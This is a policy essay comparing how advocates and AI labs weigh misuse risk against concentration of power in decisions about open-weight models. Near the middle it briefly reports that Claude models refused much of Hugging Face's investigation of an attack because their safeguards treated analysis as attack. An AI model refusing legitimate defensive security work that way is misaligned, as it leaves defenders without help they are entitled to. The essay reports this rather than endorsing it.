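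He comes closest to ranking dangers by severity when he writes about foreign rivals. He is almost certain that falling behind in AI would be "a larger and longer term national security issue" than any single problem that arises while companies build it. This explicitly ranks outcomes by severity, and the single problems presumably include a biological attack. But the outcome he ranks as worse is the decline of American power. The sentence doesn't mention tyranny at home, and it compares outcomes only as threats to national security.

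Zuckerberg does fear tyranny at home. He warns that an imbalance between individuals and government could lead to a totalitarian state, and proposes a private mode in which even Meta couldn't read what people tell their AI. Yet he also wants labs to give the government unfinished versions of new models during training so that it can protect critical systems, and perhaps to give it a period of advantage in using them. He would probably hesitate to give the government the best AI first if he thought government tyranny was the worst possible outcome.

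Zuckerberg treats misuse mostly as a question of probability. The Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) reports that the Journal essay recommended broad access to counter cyberattacks and coordination between governments and other institutions to address biological risks. In the August essay, Zuckerberg says that history gives little indication of how likely a biological or chemical attack is. People have been able to make harmful compounds for decades, he writes, but this has "rarely become a significant issue", perhaps because it is less profitable than cybercrime. He would change the strategy if harmful examples began to emerge.

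The record is somewhat reassuring, but it comes from a time when making a biological weapon took rare expertise, and the worry is that AI will supply it. Waiting for examples also makes more sense for a closed service than for an open model. If the first example were an attack planned with published weights, Meta could change its next release but not the one the attacker had used.

### What "a bigger danger" means

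In March 2024, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*) that the concentration of power through proprietary AI is "a much bigger danger than everything else". He could mean that it would do more harm or that it is more likely to happen.

LeCun's other statements suggest that he was mostly thinking about probability. Elsewhere, he dismissed the misuse of open models as an "imagined catastrophe", so he probably considers it unlikely. On the podcast, he described a bad future where a few companies control everybody's information diet. Reading his remark as a ranking of severity would mean that he thinks this is worse than an engineered pandemic. He may, but his statements don't establish that, because he could rank concentrated control as the greater danger just by thinking the pandemic is very unlikely.

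The same problem affects a commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, which says that the "greater risk right now" with open models is that government restrictions will harm innovation and liberty, rather than a security risk. "Right now" suggests that the comparison depends on present circumstances. A restriction's harms are nearly certain once it becomes law, while a misuse catastrophe might never happen. Someone could therefore consider restriction the greater risk today and still believe that the catastrophe would be a thousand times worse.

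In 2023 the dispute was mainly about whether governments should license the development of powerful models. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, opposed this in an essay whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Jeremy Howard on AI Safety and the Age of Disenlightenment* (2023). He warned that strict licensing and surveillance would concentrate power and might roll back "the societal gains of the Enlightenment". Few advocates have described a worse political outcome. Howard also thought the controls would probably be ineffective or counterproductive. If he was right, they would reduce freedom without making people much safer, so even someone who feared a pandemic far more than tyranny should have opposed them.

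Howard had made a broader claim that May with the philosopher Seth Lazar and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023), they say the history of technology suggests that the greatest risks come from "the people who control it". They were answering people who feared extinction from AI, so they were mainly comparing these risks with what the technology might do by itself. Their claim doesn't separate centralization from misuse, because a terrorist with a downloaded model also controls it.

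### How much one more release adds

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, Narayanan among them, turned doubts about misuse into a method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They proposed that anyone assessing the danger of open models should work through six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry out the attack and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
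3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Show how much risk open models add.
5. Consider how easily society could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

An open model can write a convincing scam email, but so can a patient criminal or a closed model whose operator doesn't notice. Spam filters and browser warnings work regardless of who wrote the email. The added risk from an open model is the number of extra victims after accounting for these alternatives and defenses, and it may be small even though scams do enormous damage in total.

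Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies of misuse had not done enough to establish the added risk. In their own assessments, open models added little risk in automated discovery of software flaws, partly because defenders could also use AI. The added risk was considerable for fake intimate images, where good defences were hard to find. Assessing added risk therefore doesn't always favour release.

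All six steps help estimate dm, the break-even formula's term for the change in the probability of misuse. None of them compares a pandemic with tyranny, so someone who considers a pandemic the worst possible outcome and someone who would prefer a pandemic to a dictatorship can both accept the whole framework. Readers can also easily mistake a finding of too little evidence that open models add risk for a finding that they add none.

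Zuckerberg used a similar comparison in his July 2024 open letter about Meta's Llama models. He argued there that open source would keep power from being concentrated in a small number of companies (quoted in Fortune, 2025). He also wrote that a discussion of harm should start from whether a model helps people do more damage than a quick web search would. A year later, Fortune reported, he had become more cautious about which models to open. He may have come to fear concentration less, or to think new models could do more for criminals, or Meta's business plans may have changed. Meta started publishing weights again in August 2026 with a model called Muse Glimmer.

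Later models have made the 2024 finding on software flaws look dated. By April 2026, Anthropic considered its Mythos model so good at finding such flaws that it restricted access. The comparison with a web search is also weaker now that models carry out long technical tasks as well as answer questions.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents provides a little evidence about how open models affect security. The Cato commentary attributes the attack to Claude, apparently by mistake. According to Brookings, Hugging Face tried to use Claude models to investigate, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like launching one. A version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did help. Advocates cite this as a success for defenders. It also shows that an open model can do security work that leading closed services refuse,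 and an attacker could have downloaded the same model just as easily. The episode doesn't show how much GLM-5.2 would help an attacker, because analysing a break-in is different from committing one.

Cato cites a January 2026 study that found that open models perform at over 90% of the level of closed ones. Anyone who argues that open models are nearly as good as closed ones will find it harder to also argue that they add almost nothing to what criminals can do. An average across many tests is also a poor measure of a rare skill such as designing a pathogen, where the last few percentage points might matter most.

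However, better open models also raise the baseline. Once anyone can download a powerful Chinese model, an American model of the same ability may add little risk. That is a reasonable argument for a developer deciding whether to release one model, but it can mislead a government setting rules for many. Suppose ten models come out in succession, and each raises the chance of a misuse catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over the existing baseline. Each increase looks negligible, but together they add a full percentage point. A government that judged each model separately would approve all ten without deciding whether the total was acceptable. Washington can fairly treat Chinese releases as part of the baseline if it has no way to stop them, but it has some control over American releases.

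### What advocates want governments to do

Most advocates want governments to avoid restricting open models early. The industry signatories, Brookings, Cato and Zuckerberg all take roughly this position. They can hold it without ranking tyranny above a pandemic, if they think the added risk is small or unproven and the benefits are large. Zuckerberg adds that delaying American models by even a month could let foreign ones overtake them. But he promises only that Meta will release "some" models, and its independent directors will approve the safety criteria.

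Advocates also ask for public investment. The signatories want more computing power for start-ups and researchers, along with shared datasets and tools for evaluating models. Konwinski proposes a research commons, where scientists from many institutions could use frontier-scale computing without joining a private lab. He rejects "openness at all costs". A commons could reduce a few companies' control even if it kept a dangerous model's weights on its own computers, so people who think misuse is the worse harm could support it too. Support for public computing is therefore weak evidence of which danger someone ranks higher.

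Some advocates would rather punish misuse than limit release. Howard argued in his essay that governments should regulate what people do with AI instead of who may develop it. Penalties work well against fraud because a fraudster wants to stay free and spend the money. They are much less likely to deter someone willing to die in the pandemic he starts, and they do nothing for the people already infected. Advocates who rely on penalties are probably either thinking of milder misuse or assuming that the worst kinds are improbable.

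Zuckerberg proposes that labs help the police identify people who misuse their systems. This could work for a closed service, but a lab can't see what someone does with weights on a private computer. His suggestion that governments limit the production and distribution of dangerous materials fits open models better, because an attacker needs the materials whichever model gave the instructions. He also wants faster approval of new treatments. Vitalik Buterin and other d/acc writers have gone much further in developing this approach, which strengthens defences instead of restricting models.

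### Whether the ranking depends on modest AI

Critics can object that many advocates don't expect AI to become very powerful. If so, these advocates fear concentration because it could mean expensive software and biased chatbots, and they aren't worried about misuse because they believe models will never be much help in making a pathogen. Their reasons for ranking concentration above misuse would then be of little use in deciding what to do with AI that could overthrow a government or design a plague.

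This describes some of them well. LeCun has long argued that language models won't reach human-level intelligence, and Narayanan and Kapoor have described AI as a "normal technology" whose effects will spread over decades. If either view is right, extreme misuse is less likely, but so is AI-enabled tyranny. An advocate who thinks AI will be strong enough to sustain a dictator but too weak to help a terrorist has to explain the difference. LeCun could answer that a mediocre chatbot consulted by billions of people could give its owner great influence over what they believe, while only a very capable model would help a novice make a weapon. But if models do become that capable, his comparison from 2024 no longer applies, and he would need a new one.

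The objection is harder to apply to the others. Konwinski accepts that AI could create civilizational dangers. Zuckerberg expects superintelligence soon and treats its arrival as a reason to distribute it. Howard argued in 2023 that if AI did become powerful enough to be a catastrophic threat, restricting who could develop it might make things worse by creating an imbalance of power severe enough to destroy society. He thus puts centralization on the same scale as the catastrophes that safety researchers fear, but his argument still depends on his prediction that restrictions would produce that imbalance.

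## Frontier labs: fear of authoritarian states and fear of misuse

Amodei is one of the few people in the dispute who say which danger they put first. In his July 2026 post for Anthropic, his "primary concern" is authoritarian dominance, and his "secondary concern" covers both misuse and AI that doesn't act as people intend. This ranking doesn't show which outcome he thinks would be worse, and it explains less of his position on open weights than readers might expect.

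### Two concerns and three measures

Amodei argues that banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, which US officials were reportedly considering, would address neither the threat from authoritarian states nor the risk of misuse. He writes that the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army, for its drones, and to the Ministry of State Security, for surveillance. No American company could download such a model, so a ban wouldn't affect it. A ban also wouldn't stop terrorists or criminals, because they are unlikely to be "legitimate US businesses".

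Anthropic supports three other measures:

- **Chip controls.** The United States would stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Amodei calls this the most direct way to block authoritarian dominance. He thinks it would also help indirectly against misuse, by hampering the training of models that US law can't reach.
- **Action against distillation.** Amodei thinks industrial-scale distillation can bring Chinese labs within a few months of American ones. Many of the companies he accuses publish their weights, but he considers that far less important than their backing from an authoritarian state.
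- **Mandatory testing.** Developers would have to test all sufficiently capable models for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

Of Amodei's proposals, only the testing requirement could stop a developer from publishing weights, and he justifies it by the risk of misuse, which he ranks second among his concerns. Someone who feared a pandemic far more than Chinese domination could therefore adopt his release policy unchanged. Even someone with no fear of China could keep the tests, though they would lose the main reason for the chip controls.

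Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes the tests in more detail. An independent examiner would assess every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that presented unacceptable risks. Amodei compares this to the regulation of airplanes and also wants the government to be able to reverse a release.

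The same rules would apply to open and closed models, but open models would probably find them harder to satisfy. A regulator couldn't withdraw a published model that turned out to be dangerous, so a cautious examiner would want a wider margin of safety before approving it. Anthropic's protection against biological weapons also depends on Anthropic running the model. A separate program checks the model's answers and blocks dangerous ones, which Amodei says accounts for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. A terrorist who downloaded the weights would run the model without that program.

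Amodei leaves open the possibility that developers will find ways to make open models safe. He mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in modules, and says tests should determine how much risk remains.

Concentration of power isn't among the four risks. A closed model could pass every test while giving its developer great influence over elections, if it was no use to hackers or bioweapon makers and stayed under human control. Amodei recognizes the problem and wants other laws to protect civil liberties. But his examiner would have no reason to approve a slightly riskier open model even if it made a monopoly less likely, because the tests would measure only the misuse risk a release adds, not any concentration of power it prevents.

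### What Amodei fears more

Amodei's July post refers readers to his much longer essay from January 2026, where he imagines AI as a country of 50 million geniuses in a data centre and asks what a national security adviser should worry about. He separates "misuse for destruction", such as a terrorist making a virus, from "misuse for seizing power". The second is a form of centralization, even though he calls it misuse.

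Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* compares centralization with misuse more directly than the post does. He writes that we should worry about the seizure of power "likely substantially more so" than about destruction by individuals and small groups. He treats AI that acts against human intentions as a separate risk, so this comparison doesn't include it.

Even this doesn't establish which outcome Amodei considers worse. In discussing destruction, he describes mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in existing life. They might be indigestible to anything on Earth, and in the worst case they could destroy all life. The worst outcome he describes from a seizure of power is a global totalitarian dictatorship. Many people would consider the end of all life worse, and Amodei doesn't say that he disagrees.

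Amodei may worry more about dictatorship because he thinks it is more likely. He writes that AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the "default outcome" within China, while he describes mirror life as an obscure risk with much scientific uncertainty. He also doubts that someone will carry out a biological attack as soon as it becomes widely possible, though he sees a serious risk of a major attack over a few years, with potentially millions of casualties. He has said that dictatorship worries him more, but this doesn't establish which outcome he thinks would be worse.

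### Who might seize power

The January essay also lists the groups that might use AI to seize or abuse power. Amodei says the list is "in order of severity", but his reasons are mostly about ability and likelihood. The Chinese Communist Party comes first because it combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and an existing surveillance state. AI companies come last because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, which makes them less likely to succeed but wouldn't make their rule any milder than a party's.

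Open weights would affect the four groups differently. Amodei doesn't assess these effects, so the last column of the table is an inference from his descriptions.

| Group in the January essay | Does the July post warn about it? | Possible effect of open weights on its power |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party | Yes | Little, if it can use Chinese labs' models anyway |
| Democracies with advanced AI | No | Weaker, because citizens keep tools the government can't switch off |
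| Other non-democratic countries with large data centres | Only as part of "authoritarian governments" | Stronger, because they gain models they couldn't build |
| AI companies | No | Weaker, because customers have an alternative |

Amodei's claim that open weights are irrelevant to authoritarian power is more convincing for China, which can build strong models of its own, than for a dictatorship that has data centres but no leading AI company. In the essay, Amodei worries that such a government could seize a data centre and use the AI inside it. If the best models had open weights, the government could download one instead. Amodei doesn't make this centralization argument against publishing weights.

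"Irrelevant" also fits awkwardly with a paper the company published in May. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes competition with China on several fronts, including whose AI the world economy runs on. It warns that China could make up for weaker models by using AI more effectively at home and driving global adoption of "subsidized, low-cost AI". Publishing weights is an obvious way to encourage adoption. Amodei could reply that market share is separate from the military superiority and repression he warned about in July. The company had also paid less attention to openness in May because Chinese labs seemed to be keeping their best models private. Then, in July, Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and Alibaba promised to publish a very large Qwen model.

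The omission of AI companies has a bigger effect on the release decision. Reducing the power of a few companies is one of the main benefits advocates expect from open weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a model adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a misuse catastrophe and has no effect on the chance of Chinese domination. If those are the only two dangers, only the ordinary benefits can justify publication. Now suppose publication also lowers the chance that a company seizes power by 0.02 percentage points. Publication is then worthwhile even without ordinary benefits if rule by that company would be more than five times as bad as the misuse catastrophe. Amodei might reject these numbers, but someone who read only the July post wouldn't know that reducing companies' power could count in favor of publication.

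Amodei's January essay also gives advocates of open weights an argument that he doesn't discuss. He imagines a world divided among several powers with strong AI, each of which represses its own people. He thinks such governments would be very hard to overthrow because "the populations don’t have powerful AI to defend themselves". Gladstein argues that open weights would give dissidents powerful AI. Amodei could answer that power comes from running millions of copies at once, which takes a data centre, so the police could run far more copies than a protester with a laptop. But that answer would depend on who owns the computers, and a group that could rent enough of them would be better off with open weights.

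### Does a foreign threat divert attention from the labs?

Some critics think Amodei's emphasis on China distracts from the power of companies like his own. In a reply to the July post, the programmer who blogs as antirez argued that the danger is a few chief executives making hard choices for humanity without the necessary background or legitimacy. He also doubts that China would be more likely than the United States to use advanced AI to lock in a military advantage.

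Another critique, *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, takes up Amodei's admission that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression in China. It argues that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic of a country and doesn't show that the country threatens anyone else. This is a fair objection to treating repression at home as proof of aggression abroad, but Amodei also makes a separate argument about aggression. He writes that if one country's military controlled AI far beyond everyone else's, a conflict would resemble a war between humans and mice. This would be true of any country, including the United States.

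Amodei argues that an American lead would be safe because democracies usually have safeguards against turning their armies and spies on their own citizens. He concedes that some of those safeguards are eroding, and that AI could help a government get around them because so few people would need to cooperate. He proposes strict limits on domestic surveillance and propaganda, and suggests the United States might even need a constitutional amendment.

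In the same essay, Amodei lists AI companies as a danger, though he admits that this is "somewhat awkward" for the head of one. He says they could, for instance, use their products to manipulate millions of customers. He doubts that ordinary corporate governance can control them and thinks their ties to government need limits. The charge of diversion is therefore wrong about the essay, but it is stronger against the July post, where he mentions neither AI companies nor democratic governments as possible tyrants.

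That post responded to a debate about Chinese models, so some narrowing was natural. But Amodei is also gentler on companies than on China in the January essay. He wants the US government to deny China chips by law, while for AI companies he recommends close public scrutiny and suggests that they might promise not to take certain actions, such as stockpiling military hardware. He later called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. This would bind Anthropic, but only for the four risks that his tests cover.

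Amodei's remedy for Chinese power could also increase American power. In May, Anthropic argued that tighter chip controls and action against distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months for the United States and its allies. American labs would hold much of that lead, and the US government would have influence over them. Amodei warns of a runaway advantage because each generation of AI can help build the next, and this would be just as true for an American leader as for a Chinese one. He would presumably accept this as the smaller danger, but that is a judgement about whom to trust, and China's record alone can't support it.

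Anthropic's ties to Washington give critics a reason to examine Amodei's claims about China more carefully, but they don't make those claims false. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that the company had a US defence contract worth up to $200 million, although the two sides later fell out.

Antirez seems to rank the dangers differently from Amodei and is more relaxed about open weights. He thinks governments are less dangerous than a few individuals causing an apocalypse with a virus, or AI escaping its developers' control. Yet he calls open weights the mildest AI risk. A closed model is only a few terabytes, so one employee with the wrong goals could leak it, and he expects the first serious accident to happen inside a lab. By contrast, he says, developers publish open models after testing them, usually when similar closed models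 have been available for some time.

Antirez's claim about leaks depends on how likely they are, because a leak might happen, while publication certainly gives everyone the weights. But if he is right that dangerous models will get out anyway, publishing a slightly older one adds little misuse risk. He and Amodei therefore disagree about policy partly because they disagree about facts. They also disagree about governments. Antirez thinks the need for many people to cooperate limits what a government can do, while Amodei fears AI because it could remove that need.

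### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has been deciding whether to publish weights for longer than Anthropic has. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs, but published only a small version. The company worried that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations on a large scale. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

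A staged release divides one irreversible decision into several smaller ones, so the developer can watch what people do with a weak model before publishing a stronger one. This works for spam, which a weak model can already write. But it works badly for biological weapons if only the strongest version can help make one, because the earlier stages would give no warning. OpenAI's caution in 2019 shows that it would delay a release over fairly mild misuse, but not how it would weigh misuse against tyranny.

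In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, its researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as possible by training it further on biological tasks with access to web browsing, and on hacking challenges. They reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that the modified model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" danger level in both fields. They also found that it increased the biological capabilities available from open models at most slightly.

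This was a better test for an open-weight model than checking whether it refused dangerous requests, since anyone could remove the refusals after release. It also used two standards. The comparison with other open models measured how much gpt-oss added to the existing risk, a standard that loosens as each new release raises the baseline. The "High" level is supposed to stay fixed, so it can limit how much risk builds up over a long series of small increases. Neither standard measured how publication affected anyone's political power.

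OpenAI also supports open weights in public policy. Axios reports that OpenAI and Google signed the July 2026 industry letter after initially abstaining. Signing didn't oblige either company to publish a model. OpenAI's decisions therefore reveal more about its view of misuse than of centralization, and its ranking of the two is undetermined.

Google's position looks similar. It publishes the weights of its Gemma models but keeps its leading Gemini models closed, and its signature doesn't show whether it considers misuse or concentrated power worse.

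### Dean Ball's argument against an open-weight world

Dean Ball leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team and was previously the main staff author of the Trump White House's AI Action Plan. He thinks a world dominated by open weights could end with the government in charge of AI, whereas advocates usually present open weights as protection against concentrated power.

He made the argument in a post on X about Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026, which onusoz (2026) reproduces. Open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist", he writes, because they discourage further investment in AI. He considers "full AI communism" a probable outcome, with the state providing AI as "digital public infrastructure". The post is brief, but the reasoning seems to be:

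1. If free models are nearly as good as the best ones, customers will pay less for the best ones.
2. AI companies will then earn less, and investors will be less willing to pay for new models.
3. New models will still be extremely expensive, so the government will have to fund them.
4. A government that funds AI will end up controlling it.

Ball's evidence comes partly from his time in government. He recalls that self-described accelerationists, who want AI to advance quickly, lobbied him for a federally funded data centre. It would have cost tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, and start-ups would have used it to train models to give away. He also says every advocate of open weights he has met eventually concedes that AI will end up in the state's hands. This second claim is weak evidence because he doesn't name the advocates, so readers can't check what they conceded.

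Ball's argument would make dc negative for government tyranny in the break-even formula, because widespread publication would make tyranny more likely. If publication also raised the risk of misuse, only its ordinary benefits could justify it, and Ball would not need to decide whether a pandemic or state control was worse.

He calls state-provided AI a "dystopian hellscape" but doesn't say whether it would be better or worse than a misuse catastrophe. He thinks Kimi K3 makes the world only slightly more dangerous, and he might accept open weights at that level of risk. He expects people to notice the danger once models become more capable.

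### Ball's own view and OpenAI's

Ball's post expresses his own views, not necessarily OpenAI's. Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* explains that he remains free to write about AI policy and that his team is separate from the company's lobbying department. About a week after his post, OpenAI signed the industry letter, which includes a request for more computing power for start-ups and researchers. At a large enough scale, this would resemble the subsidized data centre that Ball opposed.

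He also held much of this view before joining the company. In *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, Ball spoke with Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models and writes the Interconnects newsletter, where the conversation appeared. Ball called a world where models become interchangeable commodities "really bleak" and described a global consortium that would fund open models as "a socialist outcome". These remarks make it less plausible that he got the argument from his new employer.

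In the same conversation, however, Ball called open weights "the insurance policy" against government control. He expects the state to want power over AI for both legitimate security reasons and bad ones, and open weights would give citizens something the state couldn't take away. He may think open weights are valuable as a backup to private industry but harmful as a replacement for it. The two positions are consistent if a modest supply of open models doesn't deter investors, though Ball doesn't say how large a supply would.

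On the podcast he called himself a "spiritual supporter of open source" who thinks its economics and security implications are difficult. He fears a government monopoly throughout, so he changed his emphasis more than his view of whom to fear.

### Replies to Ball

Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, objects that a cheap, widely available product doesn't have to come from the state. Private companies and volunteers already supply open-source software. Linux copies many functions of Windows and macOS, yet it became the basis of Android and much of the cloud-computing industry, and companies made money from the products around it. Stout argues that free models are little threat if customers keep paying for the best AI, and that if customers stop, they have decided it isn't worth the extra cost.

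Stout is right that low prices don't automatically lead to government ownership. But the comparison with Linux is weaker for models that cost far more to make. As Lambert told Ball, no company has ever given away a complementary product that cost a trillion dollars. Stout also passes over the possibility that customers will keep paying for the best AI but pay less, so that companies still train new models, but more slowly or in smaller numbers. That would support Ball's claim about investment but not his claim about communism.

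Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* points out that every answer costs money to compute, whether the model is open or closed. This limits how far an open model can undercut a closed one on price. It only partly solves the developer's problem, though, because once the weights are public, a hosting company can sell access without having paid for the training.

Scientific American reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computers. But Moonshot hadn't yet published the weights, so customers couldn't get the same model elsewhere. Its subscription sales after publication would be a better test of Ball's argument.

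In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Lambert agrees that open models will reduce the leading labs' profits and slow the most transformative AI, but he thinks this is good for society because it gives people more time to solve hard problems and leaves less power with a few labs. He doesn't expect the effect to be strong enough to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies. He thinks the comparison with communism "missed the mark".

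Lambert's position depends on open models staying slightly behind the best closed ones. He thinks it is much safer for people to use the best models through controlled services for several months before similar open ones appear, and that publishing a model far ahead of all others is dangerous. If open models do stay behind, private labs keep a product worth paying for, and the government has no need to replace them. Ball's argument is stronger if the gap closes completely, because investors would be funding models that customers could soon get elsewhere for much less.

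Government funding also might not lead to government control. A government that paid for a model and published its weights couldn't take back the copies, so citizens would keep some independence from the government. But the government could still choose what to train next and stop publishing at any time. If private labs had given up by then, only the government would have the best AI, and citizens would be left with the older copies.

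## Defensive-accelerationist writers: avoiding the choice between the two harms

Vitalik Buterin fears both a few people controlling AI and many people using it to cause disasters, and he doesn't want to accept either. He co-founded Ethereum, a network that keeps financial records without a central operator. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argued that people should speed up technologies that make attacks fail, because a society that is hard to attack has less need of a powerful protector. He calls this d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential, which means developing some technologies sooner than others.

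Buterin wrote when effective accelerationism, or e/acc, was gaining followers. Its supporters want technology to advance as fast as possible. He shares much of their enthusiasm and thinks that even a decade of delay can do immense harm. But he doesn't expect the profit motive to lead people to favour protective technologies over dangerous ones, so he wants them to choose deliberately.

Buterin also thinks safety from attack makes free government easier. Switzerland could leave much of its power to local governments partly because mountains protected it from invaders. Where attack is easy, Buterin (2025) writes in *d/acc*, there is a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody offering protection and then staying in charge permanently. Misuse can therefore lead to centralization. If published weights helped someone start a pandemic, frightened voters might accept mass surveillance, and the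 release would have made tyranny more likely. In the break-even formula, this effect would make dc smaller and perhaps negative.

### Defences that need no overseer

Many of Buterin's examples concern disease. He wants people to check sewage for unfamiliar viruses and search public posts for clusters of illness. Because anybody could do this, a government would struggle to hide an outbreak. Filters and ultraviolet lamps would remove viruses from indoor air, protecting everyone in a room without anyone having to check who is ill. Local laboratories would follow openly published instructions to make nasal-spray vaccines that people could give themselves.

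In a 2024 podcast interview with Rob Wiblin of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Buterin applied this plan to an imaginary virus that kills 45% of the people who catch it, with each patient infecting 18 others. He thought that cleaner air could plausibly cut the 18 to nine or fewer. Even at nine, vaccines, masks and other measures would have to prevent almost 90% of the remaining infections to reach one per patient, the point at which an outbreak stops growing.

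To protect computers, Buterin wants AI that finds flaws in programs before their release, and formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its author intended. Developers can use both without asking anyone's permission. He also favours zero-knowledge proofs, a type of cryptography that lets people prove one fact about themselves without revealing anything else. A website could use them to keep out large numbers of fake accounts without collecting anyone's passport.

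One of his favourite defences against false claims is Community Notes on the social network X. Users write corrections to each other's posts, and X displays the ones that win approval across the political spectrum, so no official has to decide what is true.

He would also like homes and villages to produce more of their own electricity and food, because he expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains. Local supplies would also make a cyberattack on the power grid less deadly, though they wouldn't stop it. In the formula, they would lower Sm, the severity of a misuse catastrophe, while secure software would lower dm, the added chance of one.

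Paying for all this is difficult, because a company can't earn much from a vaccine recipe it gives away. In the interview, Buterin said that many neglected pandemic defences would need at most about $5 billion of government money. His own funding for them began by accident, when he received a huge quantity of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu and gave much of it to a Covid relief group in India. The group converted it into about $470 million, and part of the money went to Balvi, which funds open-source work on airborne diseases. Buterin has since proposed deep funding, a system in which people compare pairs of projects and AI models extend their judgements to many more. This could help divide money without a central planner, but it doesn't supply the money.

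### What Buterin fears most

Buterin ranks extinction by AI as worse than an artificial pandemic. He calls extinction "(almost) the worst possible way" for AI to make the world worse, and says that a pandemic or a nuclear war would leave survivors to rebuild. But the extinction he describes comes from a superintelligent AI turning against people, which is loss of control, so his ranking doesn't compare centralization with misuse.

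He fears rule by a small group because AI could remove two old limits on rulers. The first is that rulers can't watch everyone. Emperors could never watch every province, but AI can interpret the recordings from millions of cameras. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he described how Russian police let a protest happen, identify the participants by facial recognition and visit them days or months later. The second is that rulers need soldiers to cooperate, and soldiers can refuse an order, which robots won't do. Without these limits, he writes, a totalitarian regime might stay "locked in" forever.

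Buterin doesn't directly say whether a permanent tyranny would be worse than a pandemic, but his reasoning suggests that he thinks so. He considers extinction worse than a pandemic because nobody would be left to rebuild, and under a permanent tyranny nobody could rebuild either. This is better evidence of a ranking than most writers on open weights provide, but it comes from his choice of words. He also gives no probability for tyranny, so his ranking remains undetermined.

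It is even harder to tell how he ranks extinction against permanent tyranny. In 2024 he put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at 8% or 9%, slightly lower than the year before. He has warned that restricting AI to a few licensed developers might reduce the risk of extinction but make permanent totalitarianism more likely. He doesn't say how much of one risk he would accept to avoid the other.

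He objects to central control mainly because people might never escape it. He calls central control a spectrum, and in 2025 he was willing to consider a worldwide limit on computing power for one or two years, which suggests he doesn't find all of it intolerable. Probability also matters to him. He told Wiblin that people might accept their own government running the world, but should imagine a major government picked at random. He also thinks authorities can cause the disasters they are supposed to prevent. His example is that government-funded research on making viruses more dangerous may have started the Covid pandemic, whose origin is still disputed.

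Buterin cites nine small polls he ran on social media. He asked whether people would rather see one organization get advanced AI ten years before everyone else or everyone wait ten years. A majority preferred the delay in all nine, by at least two to one in seven. The results surprised him, since he thinks delay is very harmful. The polls show that his followers dislike monopoly, but not how they rank it against misuse, because immediate access for everyone wasn't one of the answers.

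### A third option, but no rule on release

Someone who considers both harms unacceptable can't be satisfied with either release or restriction if each leaves one of the harms in place, so they have to look for a way to change the odds. In the invented example earlier, release added 1 percentage point of misuse risk and the break-even ratio was 2. If better defences stopped nine in ten of the added catastrophes, release would add only 0.1 points and the ratio would fall to 0.2. Even someone who thought tyranny was only a quarter as bad as the misuse catastrophe could then support release.

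In the interview, Wiblin ranked AI acting against human intentions as his top concern, with AI-enabled totalitarianism not far behind. He said that if most people agree both are serious and disagree only about which ranks higher, they may have more in common than they realize, and Buterin agreed. If so, a policy that reduces misuse without centralizing power could win support from people with opposite rankings.

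However, d/acc doesn't specify whether a developer should publish a particular model today. Buterin's suggestions on release have varied. In 2023 he asked whether people might support banning extremely advanced AI research while requiring all other models to be open source. In 2024 he suggested exempting from regulation any model that runs on ordinary consumer hardware. He reasoned that open models offer privacy and independence only to people who can run them at home.

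That exemption would cover stronger models every year, so a rule that now protects harmless chatbots could eventually protect a model that helps design viruses. Buterin expects that a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier. By 2026 he was welcoming a compressed version of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 that could run on personal machines with 90 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to CoinTurk's *DeepSeek V4’ün 2-bit sürümü yerel AI ile Ethereum gizliliğini güçlendirebilir*.

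Buterin also doubts that spreading AI widely would be enough to prevent tyranny. Zuckerberg wants many competing AI systems to keep one another in check. Buterin calls a similar idea "polytheistic AI" and worries that it would be unstable, because an AI that can improve itself might turn a small lead into total dominance. Ethereum has had a milder version of this problem. Over 70% of the network once depended on one popular program, and that share fell below 45% only because people worked to reduce it. In the long term, Buterin hopes humans will merge with AI through brain implants and eventually become superintelligent themselves. Wiblin objected that dangerous AI would probably arrive long before the implants.

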